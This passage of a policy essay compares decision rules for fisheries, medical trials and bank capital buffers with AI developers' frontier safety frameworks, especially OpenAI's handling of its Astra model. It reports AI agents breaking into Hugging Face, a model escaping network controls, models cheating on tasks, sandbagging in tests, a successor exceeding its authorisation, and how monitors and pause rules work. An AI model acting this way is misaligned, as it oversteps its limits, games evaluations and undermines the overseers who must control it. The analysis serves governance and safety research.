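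The committee chose this indicator because the credit ratio had tended to rise well above its trend before the most serious banking crises. Property and share prices were less suitable because they fell back towards their trends long before banks came under strain, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too early. The thresholds of 2 and 10 also come from past crises, which play the same role here as simulations do in fisheries.

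The guide can still mislead regulators when GDP falls. If GDP drops by 4% and total credit stays the same, a credit-to-GDP ratio of 150% rises to about 156%. The trend barely changes, so the gap grows from 6 percentage points to about 12, and the guide doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%. Regulators who followed it would demand more capital during a recession, when banks need to use the capital they have. The Basel Committee therefore warns authorities to check whether a wider gap reflects more credit or less output.

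### Guided discretion

The Basel Committee's answer to misleading signals is known as *guided discretion*. Each authority must calculate the guide, disclose it regularly and take it into account, but may set a higher or lower buffer using any other evidence it considers relevant. It should explain what information it used and how. The committee recommends reviewing the evidence at least every quarter, and commenting publicly at least once a year and whenever the buffer changes. Authorities may give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

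This is a much weaker constraint than a fisheries metarule. The authority can depart from the guide without finding exceptional circumstances, and there is no minimum size of departure to discourage small adjustments. The duty to give reasons therefore has to be the main restraint on departures.

European authorities have used this freedom so fully that their decisions have little connection with the guide. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) compared the guide with authorities' decisions in the European Union, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. If authorities had followed the guide, the buffer would have risen by about one percentage point for each point the guide rose. The estimated change was −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. The credit gap and the credit ratio together explained only about 5% of the variation in buffers.

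The guide was at zero in at least three quarters of the observations, so in those cases there was no recommended buffer for authorities to refuse. Lending had slumped after the crisis while the slow-moving trend stayed high. At the median, credit was about 17% of GDP below its trend, and it would have had to rise by almost 19% of GDP relative to that trend before the guide left zero. On average, authorities required a buffer of 0.30%, compared with 0.16% under the guide.

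Much of the difference comes from countries that adopted a *positive neutral* approach, in which an authority keeps a buffer above zero in normal times so that it has something to release after a shock unrelated to lending, such as a pandemic. Nine of the countries in the study had done this by 2023, and their buffers were about one percentage point higher than the others'. In the terms used for fisheries, they had revised the rule instead of overriding it each quarter.

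Döme and Sigmund also found that buffers were about 0.4 percentage points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision. This might reflect industry influence, but the evidence is weak because the result is significant only at the 10% level and few countries fund supervision without money from the banks.

### The cost of waiting

Reviewers worried most about inaction. Lagaria (2021) writes in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* that a general "inaction bias" prevailed among member states before the pandemic. Waiting is made worse by the notice period before a buffer takes effect. Germany's authority, for example, decided on a 0.25% buffer in the second quarter of 2019 but released it in March 2020, before it had taken effect, so banks there never faced a buffer requirement above zero.

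Following the guide might have helped before 2007. Döme and Sigmund calculate that it would have required EU banks to hold about €287 billion more capital by the end of 2006, compared with the roughly €240 billion that governments later spent supporting financial institutions. They describe the €287 billion as an upper bound because some banks could have met part of the requirement with capital they already held above the minimum. An EU-wide total also cannot show whether the capital would have been in the banks that lost money.

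Reviews in 2025 concluded that authorities should build buffers earlier and rely less on the credit gap. In January that year, the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a joint report supporting the positive neutral approach (A&O Shearman, *EU joint report on use of countercyclical capital buffer*, 2025). The report also suggested that EU law give the gap less prominence (Finadium, *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*). Detken, Hempell and Pirovano (2025) argue in *Macroprudential and monetary policy interaction* that building buffers early also makes it easier for central banks to fight inflation without endangering banks.

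Authorities seem to have moved in that direction. On average, they tightened their overall stance in 2025, according to the risk board's annual report, published in 2026 and summarized in Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*. That finding covers all their tools, so it is only indirect evidence about this buffer. One objection to using this buffer for every kind of shock is that it may overlap with the systemic risk buffer, a separate requirement with a similar purpose. The Florence School of Banking and Finance raises this point but concludes that having both may be sensible.

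If the default buffer is 1% rather than zero, banks still have a buffer when the regulator cannot decide what to do. ICCAT applies the same idea with its automatic 10% cut in the bluefin catch.

### Comparing the three settings

| | Fisheries | Medical trials | Countercyclical buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Years | Months to years | Often decades, because crises are rare |
| Who sees the evidence | Scientists, governments and often industry | The committee and its statistician, until the trial ends | The public, through the guide and published reasons |
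| Who decides | Usually governments, on scientists' advice | The sponsor, on an independent committee's advice | A national authority |
| Ease of reversal | Catch limits can change, but dead fish cannot return | A continuing trial can stop later; a stopped one can seldom restart | Cuts are immediate; increases can take a year |
| Harm from too little caution | A depleted stock | Patients receive a useless or dangerous drug | Bank failures, public rescues and scarce credit |
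| Harm from too much caution | Lost catches and wages | Patients wait for a useful drug | More expensive credit |

A trial committee has the best chance of learning whether it judged well, but only if it continues the trial. The CHARM committee continued, and could check its decision against the final results. Once the women in the oestrogen trial had stopped taking their pills, no later data could show what the remaining years of treatment would have done. Whatever a fisheries commission decides, it can't observe what the alternative would have done. Bank regulators can compare several countries, but may wait decades for a crisis that tests their buffers.

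The difference in confidentiality follows from how people would use the information. Doctors and patients who knew the interim results could spoil the trial, so the committee keeps them confidential. Banks need to know about a higher requirement in advance so that they can raise the money. Fishing fleets also need notice of a catch limit, but the example of trial committees suggests that a fisheries body could keep the quotas at stake hidden while its scientists decide whether to make an exception.

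Trial committees also have less power to enforce their independent judgment than the others do. Their members have no stake in the result, but the sponsor can reject their advice. This worked in the oestrogen trial because the sponsor was a public health agency with no drug to sell. A company whose sales were at risk would have had a reason to side with the members who wanted to continue the trial.

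How easily a decision can be reversed is the best guide to how much evidence it needs. When the evidence is balanced, a committee should lean towards the option it can still change at the next review. For a trial that often means continuing, for a bank buffer it means keeping the capital in place, and for a fish stock it means the smaller catch. But leaning this way can cause harm that builds up over several reviews. A trial committee that postpones its decision at every review keeps half the patients on what may be the worse treatment.

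## How AI developers decide when the evidence about a model is mixed

Developers of advanced AI also have to choose between steps they can reverse and steps they can't. A company can resume training a model after a pause, but it can't undo an attack someone has carried out with a model it released. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that sets *capability thresholds*, or levels of ability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards or stop. These policies leave much more to judgement than a harvest control rule does, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has applied its rule or departed from it.

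### What triggers a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model at High. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is at Critical if it can do either of these things:

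- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

No single test can establish either condition. OpenAI runs automated tests with marks fixed in advance, and a score above the mark suggests that a model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are.

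OpenAI's framework gives some direction for conflicting results. It treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If a model performs worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the testers should find a way around this or use a cautious upper estimate. A low score therefore counts for less than a high one, which is reasonable because a model that fails to complete an attack may only have lacked the right tools.

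The framework has no counterpart to the simulations behind a management procedure, and it doesn't estimate how often the tests would miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm. Nobody can therefore say how far a score must be from its cutoff before the group should trust it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure but objects that it hardly addresses how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The commentary concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Its author was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

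The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This resembles a fisheries rule that starts cutting the catch well before the stock reaches its danger level. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now relies on published risk reports and a safety roadmap.

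### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decision when it needs one. Disagreement among members therefore can't stop the group from giving advice, unlike in the southern bluefin tuna committee. The leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

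Medical trials also have committees that advise the people who decide, but those committees consist of outside experts, while OpenAI's group consists of company leaders chosen by the people they advise. OpenAI's chief executive can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and only the board can overrule that decision. ICCAT's governments, by contrast, cannot declare an exception unless their scientists have found one.

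The advantage is speed. The framework has a fast track for urgent risks. OpenAI published its first warning about its Astra model the day after reaching the conclusion, which a commission that meets once a year could not have done.

### Exceptions that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework contains one explicit exception. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised policy divided safety experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

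The clause has two features that would be useful to fisheries commissions. It depends on an event that OpenAI cannot bring about by itself, and it limits how far the company may lower its safeguards. The weakness is that the least careful competitor determines that limit. Suppose most developers' safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a newcomer's block 50%. OpenAI could then lower its own rate to just above 50% if it judged the added risk to be small, and another company with the same clause could follow. Each reduction might add little to the risk that the newcomer had already created, but together the reductions could add a lot.

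Competitors can also affect ordinary decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The conditions in the exception clause don't apply to that judgment, so a rival's release could make OpenAI more willing to accept a risk without formally changing its requirements.

Anthropic used to have a firmer rule, which was to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes the new policy's reason, which is that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe". *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor,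 February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's argument is sound if its pause would not affect what other companies do. The most careful developer would then fall behind, and companies that take fewer precautions would build the most capable models. But a believable promise to pause may make competitors more willing to promise the same, and that benefit disappears if everyone expects the promise to lapse under pressure. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. A critic can also object that nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so the new condition would excuse Anthropic from pausing when the old pledge was most likely to matter.

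Anthropic revised its rule by dropping the pledge, which was more open than keeping the pledge and ignoring it later. Anthropic could still slow down voluntarily. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any safety incidents.

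Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore make their precautions depend partly on their competitors, but only OpenAI's clause lists the steps the company must take before it lowers its requirements.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

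Astra is a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. The decisions about it and its successor show how much such decisions depend on a written threshold.

| Decision in 2026 | Main evidence | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Astra as possibly Critical, 7 August | Internal tests and expert assessments | Precaution, with support from the framework |
| Pause some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | A break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Astra's test results | Judgement |
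| Name Astra Critical, 1 September | New attacks on well-protected software | A written definition, applied by judgement |
| Release Astra with limits, September | Tests of its safeguards | Judgement about a written standard |
| Halt training of the most capable models after 20 September | A model's escape from network controls | Judgement |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Alignment tests | Judgement, as far as the public account shows |

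OpenAI was already cautious about cybersecurity before Astra. In August 2025 its GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise, and by November another of its models scored 76%. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company then began planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

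OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the same approach applied to the higher threshold. Based on a few days of tests and the views of experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, where it takes actions by itself.

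As with a possible decline in a fish stock, a small chance of danger can justify precautions when missing it would do much more harm than a false alarm. If wrongly treating a Critical model as safe would do 19 times as much harm as the opposite mistake, a 5% chance that the model is Critical is enough. The framework supports this caution by requiring extra safeguards for models that the company *forecasts* will reach Critical, as well as for those that have. It doesn't specify which work to pause or for how long, so the company had to decide that itself.

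A second cause of the training pause was a breach in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had placed its monitors where it expected trouble, so it had the least information where its expectations were wrong. Fisheries scientists have the same problem when a fleet stops visiting part of a stock's range.

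OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

Accounts differ on whether a written rule required the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point. In its own statement that day, OpenAI cited only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

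The difference matters because the framework's strictest instruction is also the only one that resembles a fixed rule. When a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. While the finding was preliminary, OpenAI could continue the work that met its stricter controls. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and announced in the same statement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly treated Astra as Critical without adequate safeguards, and the halt requirement had no visible effect.

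The company did not necessarily act wrongly, since introducing strong controls on suspicion was safer than waiting for conclusive evidence. But under such a rule, a developer can always avoid a full halt if it can keep treating a finding as preliminary until its safeguards are ready.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company checked a test result it doubted. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected *contamination*, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it assembled 20 severe flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

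Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra took over the computer through the browser, which only had to open a single file, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI used these results in place of the perfect score, which was suspect because the model might have relied on memorisation. The new results are better evidence because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

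The published evidence still falls short of the written definition, which refers to *many* critical systems. The examples come from a browser, an operating system and one component of a browser. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have decided that a few difficult cases implied an ability to attack other systems. Either way, OpenAI relied on judgement and chose the more cautious designation.

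The decision to release Astra required a different finding, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the remaining 8.5% meant that each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that screens requests and closer monitoring of risky accounts. It also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first.

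OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but Astra's true rate could still be above zero. If something never happens in n independent tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. With 100 tests, for example, the limit is 3%, which would mean a lot of attempts by a model that performs thousands of tasks a day. Astra might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

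### Decisions without a capability threshold

On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report, says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A safeguard had failed, and the company judged that it could not rely on the others until it had examined them, so it paused without requiring evidence that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

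Later that month, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is a failure of *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for alignment, but evidence about alignment can still affect a decision under it. OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because it consistently follows instructions, and a failed test would undermine that argument. The framework could therefore have required the company to withhold the model unless other safeguards were strong enough. The public account does not reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group reached that conclusion or the leadership made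 a broader judgement. A fisheries commission would have to publish the rule's output beside its own decision, which would make it much easier to tell whether the decision followed from the rule.

Earlier in September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. If its successor then did poorly in alignment tests, good results for one version of a model are weak evidence about the next, and each version needs its own tests.

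### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that its framework was no longer adequate and that it would revise it. In the 2025 version, the company had also said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level on 1 September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave another model the same rating on 5 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November.

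OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accompanies its older policy and covers harmful manipulation, loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described these as early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes its current practice, from training in isolated environments to release.

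OpenAI has therefore changed its practices faster than its rule. That is understandable after a break-in, but outsiders now have an old text and a series of announcements, and can't easily tell which statements bind the company.

Some of the new practices are more exact than anything in the framework. If OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Like ICCAT's automatic cut in the bluefin catch, the 30-minute rule determines what happens when people can't agree on what the evidence means.

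### When cheating changes the score

Outside measurements can also conflict. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes on half its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

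One set of results can support very different figures. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 35 and cheats in 25.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | Below 20 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 40 of 75, or 53% | Slightly above 20 hours |
| Count it as success | 65 of 100, or 65% | Well above 20 hours |

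The highest time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring method can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. Two of the three methods put the model above a threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, and the third puts it below.

More attempts would not resolve this disagreement, because the figures measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved honestly, but it probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability at the task itself, though for someone worried about hacking, the ability to get around a test's rules may be what matters. The amount of cheating is also evidence about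 alignment, whichever score a committee prefers.

The higher figures are also suspect because METR (May 2026) warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only the lowest of the three figures, 11.3 hours, is within that limit. A committee could reasonably treat it as a cautious estimate of honest ability and conclude that the upper end is unknown. It should not average the three figures, because the average would not measure anything in particular.

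### A quarter of the research without a doubling of speed

Anthropic has published two measures of how far AI is speeding up its own research, and only one suggests rapid change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it rated its model Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The other measure is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration of progress, and Anthropic found none that it could attribute to AI.

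The two are compatible. Suppose that AI leads a share p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does that part s times as fast as people did. If the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

With p at 26% and s at 5, the overall pace increases by a factor of 1.26. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the factor would be only 1.35, because people would still take as long as before to do the other 74%. To double the overall pace with s at 5, AI would have to lead about 63% of the work.

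The calculation doesn't prove that progress is well below the twofold mark, because AI can also help with work it doesn't lead. If it made the other 74% 1.5 times as fast, the overall factor would be 1.83. Anthropic's share may also not correspond to working time. The company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect the figure.

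The word "attributable" causes the greatest difficulty. To know how much AI has accelerated research, Anthropic would have to know how fast its staff would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe, and the company's computing power and workforce were changing at the same time.

Measures of acceleration also give late warnings. OpenAI's framework deals with this by defining Critical self-improvement in two ways. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustains that pace for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a four-week pace, about three generations would pass before it concluded that the model qualified. The first definition could give an earlier warning, but it requires judging what counts as superhuman.

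Anthropic's two figures should therefore have different uses. A rapid rise in the share of work that Claude leads is a reason to look more closely and prepare safeguards, while a sustained acceleration would confirm that the change has already happened. Treating the absence of a twofold acceleration as proof of safety would repeat the mistake of monitoring the total weight of cod while the young fish disappeared.

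### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the frameworks and compare successive versions, which is how Anthropic's dropped pledge became public. Outsiders can also confirm some claims about hacking ability, because the makers of the attacked software examine the flaws. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, the model rated Critical in November, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed them as high severity and began releasing fixes. Mozilla's response is good independent evidence that the flaws are real, but it doesn't show how much the researchers helped the model, and the definition of Critical depends partly on whether the model can work without help.

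Only the companies vouch for most of the other evidence, including Astra's refusal rate, its behaviour in the tests with planted targets and the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI has also published its models' *perplexity*, a measure of progress based on how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the values come from the company's internal code, so others cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that they are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

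Even basic facts about who does the safety work are disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That number is only an allegation until a court tests it, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce records it would not publish voluntarily.

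OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

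The assessors could confirm or contradict claims that nobody outside the company can now check. But OpenAI chose them, and its protocols cover the scope of their work, how disputes are resolved and when they may publish. None of the roles ITPro describes includes a vote on whether to release a model. If an assessor's findings conflict with OpenAI's own tests, the company's leadership will still decide which to believe.

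## Whether AI monitoring should follow a rule with an exception procedure

An exception procedure modelled on fisheries would take part of that choice away from a company's leaders. The developer would agree in advance which test results lead to which safeguards, and people outside the company would judge whether conditions had become exceptional. A search found no published work comparing AI monitoring with fisheries management procedures, so this comparison is new, and specialists in either field have yet to examine it.

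The closest work draws on adaptive governance, an approach that began in environmental policy, in which regulators keep monitoring a problem and revise their rules as they learn. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) proposes this approach for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a similar proposal and criticises the European Union's AI Act for leaving unclear what information would change the list of high-risk systems. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws lessons from nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. A management procedure is more specific than adaptive governance because it fixes the response to each result and sets a standard for departing from that response.

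### What others have proposed

Many developers' policies already contain part of a decision rule. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls the idea an *if-then commitment*. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists twelve developers with published policies and includes capability thresholds among the elements they share. These commitments specify what a developer must do once a model reaches the threshold, but conflicting tests leave it unclear whether the model has reached it.

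Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who study AI governance, also consider *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not to determine what a company does, because estimates of the probability of harm are still unreliable.

Experts agree more about who should set thresholds than about what should happen when a model crosses one. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 experts for their views on 98 statements, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose any breach. They did not agree on what else a company should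 do after a breach. They were also divided over the role of limits on the computing power used in training, though most thought such limits should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

The survey is two years old, and the researchers warn that it may have made thresholds seem desirable, because it never asked whether they were a suitable tool. The lack of agreement about responses is still informative, because a rule needs an agreed response as well as a threshold. A fisheries commission, for example, has to agree on both the danger level for a stock and the catch allowed below it.

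Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They want limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, limits that could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model, which has become harder as models have improved.

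The main measure would be perplexity, together with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki had made a similar proposal eight days earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wants developers to stay within common limits until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that the leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability.

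Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a requirement that safety keep pace with capability. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

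Some critics think these measures are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports much of the plan but would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. People with these views would object to a rule that continues by default, however good its exception procedure.

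### The case for deciding in advance

Commercial pressure is greatest when a worrying result arrives shortly before a release. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A rule agreed months earlier can still put a company behind its rivals, but the people writing it don't know which release it will delay, so they have less reason to make it lenient.

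Anthropic's six-week training delay suggests that a company can resist the pressure without such a rule. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the shares were more than 8% higher that day. One day's price is weak evidence, because AI shares had been volatile. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself in January whether to extend it. One careful choice does not show that a company would choose the same way when further behind.

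Mixed evidence is common, which is another reason to settle the procedure early. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each of which gives the right answer 90% of the time. All five will agree in only 59% of reviews (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), so the developer will face a conflict in about two reviews out of five. If the leadership could decide from scratch after every conflict, the rule would hardly constrain it. A conflict should therefore lead to checks, and the leadership should be allowed to override the rule only after finding that the rule can no longer be trusted.

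An exception procedure also protects against a measure that stops working. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI call this problem *governance misspecification*. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* quotes their description, in which a rule uses a convenient stand-in for what it is meant to control and a new technology breaks the connection between the two. Perplexity could fail this way because a developer could make its models much more capable through step-by-step reasoning while staying within a perplexity limit. CPUE fails this way when boats get better at finding fish.

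Without an exception procedure, a developer would have to follow a broken measure or quietly ignore it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends mechanisms for replacing measures as well as for changing thresholds. Replacing a measure takes time, and the developer can use an override in the meantime. It should do so only for reasons it listed beforehand, such as evidence that a test no longer tracks ability. Outsiders could then check whether the reason applies, which is easier than judging whether the leadership was wise.

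### How likely harm must be before a pause

A committee facing mixed evidence needs to know how much doubt justifies a pause. Let p be the chance that continuing will cause serious harm, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of a needless pause. Assume for now that a pause prevents the harm. The expected losses are then

- pH if the work continues;
- (1 − p)C if it pauses.

Pausing is better when pH > (1 − p)C, which means

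p > C / (C + H).

If H is 19 times C, the bar is 1/20, or 5%. The committee should then pause even though it thinks there is a 94% chance the pause is unnecessary.

| Harm compared with a needless pause | Pause if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as costly | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

If a pause prevents only a share e of the harm, the required probability rises, and the condition becomes p > C / (C + eH). With H still 19 times C, a pause that prevents half the harm needs a 9.5% chance, and one that prevents a tenth needs about 34%. What the developer does during a pause therefore matters as much as its length. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The delay could still be worthwhile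 if the company uses it to fix its security, which is the delay's stated purpose.

The committee must also choose the right period for p. Suppose a weakness in a company's security creates a 4% chance of serious harm each quarter. This is below the 5% bar, so a committee that looks only one quarter ahead never pauses. Yet the chance of harm over two years is 28%. If one pause would fix the weakness for good, the committee should weigh the drawbacks of pausing against the risk over the full two years.

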